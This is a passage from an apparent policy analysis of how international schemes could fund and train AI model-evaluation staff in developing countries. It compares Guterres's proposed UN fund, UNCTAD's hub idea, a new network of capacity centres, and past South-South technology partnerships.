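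China mostly offers training. Besides the 5,000 training places, it plans centres for AI applications in Southeast Asia, Africa, the Arab states, Latin America and the Caribbean, and wider access to its weather-warning system, according to The Asset's *Five ASEAN countries join China-led AI group*. China's World AI Cooperation Organization started with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills. If they shared the training places equally, each would get about 34 a year. This would be plenty for a small evaluation unit if the courses taught people to test models, but the emphasis on applications suggests that few courses will.

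India's training scheme for foreign officials is much larger, though AI is only a small part of it. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) records an Indian diplomat's description of it at the New Delhi summit. The scheme has run since 1964 and pays for about 10,000 places a year on nearly 400 courses. It already has classrooms, funding and an admissions process, so adding a course on model evaluation might be the quickest way for India to help its neighbours.

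At the same session, a Saudi official presented an online introductory AI course for women with an 89% completion rate. About 6,000 women had finished it and 29,000 had registered, so the rate presumably leaves out most of those who signed up, some of whom may not have started yet. The course takes 26 hours and leads to a Microsoft certificate. It may well be a good introduction, but it is too short to teach someone to design a test of medical advice.

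### A fund of one to three billion dollars

Guterres set out his plan for a fund in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and give priority to countries where AI work has barely begun. Over two to four years, each country would acquire a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members.

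The best argument for the fund is that these countries have few other sources of money. Private investors expect too little return, and donors tend to choose particular regions. Guterres calculated that recent announcements might miss 48 vulnerable states outside Africa. Many announcements also lack a clear source of money, such as the $60 billion fund that a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create in 2025. A single fund would also spare small governments from filling in different forms for a dozen donors.

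The plan does not include model evaluation among its capacities, but evaluators could work in the national AI centres that each country would set up to manage shared equipment, assess needs and lead training. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. A ten-person evaluation unit in each would cost about $63 million a year in total, or $251 million over four years. The four-year total is a quarter of the smallest fund Guterres has in mind and about 8% of the largest, so the fund could easily afford evaluation if its donors wanted it.

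The time limit is a more serious obstacle. Guterres suggests that the fund could close once it has met its goals, because countries would by then get development loans more easily. A data centre may earn enough to repay a loan, but an office that tests models for the health ministry earns nothing. The ozone offices, which do simpler work, still need foreign grants after three decades.

Guterres also wants technology companies to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions to the fund. Raising $1 billion this way would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower one. His model is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But passengers have to pay that charge, whereas the companies could stop donating at any time.

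Company money would be particularly awkward for evaluation, because the donors would be helping to pay for tests of their own products. Guterres would limit their influence by having donors, UN bodies and recipients share control and independent experts assess the proposals. He also suggests that companies could offer cheap services in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. A ministry that runs its tests on free credits from a developer would have to consider whether it could lose them if the results are bad.

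The fund's accounts might not show how much went to testing either. Its contributions and decisions would be public, and it would publish a yearly report on results, but its financial reporting would cover only overall spending. Governments that care about evaluation could ask for a separate line for testing in the accounts, which would cost almost nothing.

The fund still appears to have no money. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres promised to begin consultations on it soon. He called for $3 billion at the New Delhi summit (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026) and was still pressing for it in Geneva in July. He leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to decide whether to keep seeking the money.

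### A hub on the climate model

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has proposed an AI hub modelled on the Climate Technology Centre and Network. According to UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), the hub would build AI capacity, promote technology transfer and coordinate technical assistance.

The design has some advantages for evaluation. Few countries need an expert on testing agents all year, so a hub could send the same person to several. Its staff could also notice when two governments want nearly the same test in the same language. If the hub acted on requests, as the climate centre does, countries would have some say in which risks it tested for.

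But the climate centre has had little money and long delays, and an AI hub might do worse. UNCTAD's proposal lacks a treaty like the one behind the climate centre, which has a regular conference where developing countries can complain. The hub would also compete for staff with AI companies, which pay far more than the UN. It would probably work only alongside a fund that paid for the projects and for an official in each country to request and follow them.

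UNCTAD's hub apparently remains a proposal. Its closest equivalent is the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which began with a joint initiative by Saudi Arabia and Kenya. By the New Delhi summit, 14 countries had nominated institutions. The network opened on 5 July 2026 at the World Trade Organization's headquarters. It had nearly 30 member organisations in 19 countries, including Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya and Senegal, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026).

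Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" that lists what it can provide to the others. The system is cheap and quick to set up, and a centre in Senegal can give help as well as receive it. However, a centre with no spare staff can't offer much. The launch announcement mentions no budget, and the members were still planning an interim secretariat.

One member, the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, plans to teach something close to evaluation. It trains local experts to "independently and systematically assess the impact of AI applications" (HIIG, 2026). These assessments cover an application's effects on society, so they are broader than tests of a model, and a ministry would need both. The institute is the only German member, and its course alone won't train enough evaluators for four continents.

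### What Brazil and India delivered in Africa

Several of these plans rely on developing countries helping one another. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reviews two earlier attempts. In one, starting in the 1970s, Brazil's agricultural research agency shared methods that had turned the country's savannah into farmland. Its partnerships with countries including Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal helped to set up research centres and raised yields in some regions.

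The methods did not always suit African conditions, and in some places they contributed to soil degradation and water shortages. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then developed versions that used less water. They had absorptive capacity, meaning they knew enough to adapt what they had received. Their experience also suggests that a test from India may need almost as much local revision in Malawi as one from Britain. Although India and Malawi are both poor, questions about caste would be as unhelpful in Malawi as questions about American insurance.

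India's Pan-African e-Network linked Indian universities and hospitals with African ones in the 2000s and 2010s, so that Indian teachers could give courses and Indian doctors could advise on patients remotely. India also provided training and credit for related projects. Sharma and Munga conclude that the partnership transferred a moderate amount of technology and strengthened technical ties. They don't say how many students or patients were involved, so it is hard to tell what they mean by "moderate".

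They attribute the delays mainly to how the partners organised the project. It ran from the top down, which made it bureaucratic, and the participants were not always clear about who was responsible for what. An evaluation project could easily have the same problems if two foreign ministries sign the agreement and leave a university and a health agency to work out the details. Remote services also train local staff only if someone plans for that. A hospital that consults an Indian specialist by video gets a useful opinion, but its own doctors don't learn the specialism without separate training. The same would be true of an African ministry that sent its models to Chennai for testing.

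Sharma and Munga recommend that technical institutions work together directly, in small groups with a deadline and a specific product to deliver. In one proposed group, regulators would try out AI rules together. A group on evaluation could use the same format to produce, for example, a shared test of health advice in Kiswahili.

They also describe LatAm-GPT, a Latin American language model for which over 30 institutions share data under licences. The institutions generally keep ownership and permit only defined uses, such as training or evaluating models. African evaluators could license their test questions in the same way, allowing evaluation but not training. Several countries could then use the same questions without publishing them. South Africa's national supercomputing centre already serves researchers in neighbouring countries, so the group might not need to buy processors.

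### Voluntary or binding

Donors have good reasons to prefer voluntary pledges. Companies and foundations own much of the expertise and equipment, and a treaty between governments would not bind them directly. Needs also change quickly in AI, so a government that promised in 2024 to pay for tests of chatbots might now prefer to pay for tests of agents. A treaty would also take years to negotiate, especially between the United States and China, whose positions are moving apart according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The network of centres, by contrast, went from an idea to a launch in about two years.

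Voluntary contributions can also raise large sums. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria relies on pledges and has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. It releases money as countries meet agreed targets, and Guterres suggests that an AI fund could do the same. But AIDS programmes can count patients on treatment, and AI capacity has no equally good measure. Guterres's example of successful training is a German course for officials. Over 87% of its graduates "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months, but a strategy does not show that anyone in the country can test a model.

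The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for governments to carry out their commitments, with financing and measurable progress, in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). *AI and the Global South* (2026), by South Centre researcher Danish, reports that only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet and that connecting everyone by 2030 would cost at least $2.6 trillion. Guterres's $3 billion is about 0.1% of that. A finance minister in a low-income country might reasonably fund power lines and cables before AI evaluators, which is another reason for outside funders to pay for the evaluators.

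The main argument for binding pledges is that people can't plan a career around voluntary ones. A statistician in Kigali who could work remotely for a foreign company has little reason to join an evaluation unit that may close in two years. Voluntary donors can also change what they fund as well as how much they give, so a unit might have to drop its tests of medical advice when its donor loses interest in health. But a binding pledge that names no sum would help very little, as the TRIPS duty has shown, and rich countries have just cut even their obligatory payments to the ozone fund. Sharma and Munga add that recipients need to commit money too, because otherwise cooperation may make them more dependent.

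Guterres's report contains a possible compromise, borrowed from vaccine finance. In that scheme, governments chose whether to take part, but those that did made legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sold bonds against the pledges, which nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in the scheme's first five years. Evaluators don't need all their money at the start, so they could use the long pledges without the bonds. Funding one country's evaluation unit for ten years would cost about $6.8 million, slightly more than the value of Italy's processor time at $4 an hour.
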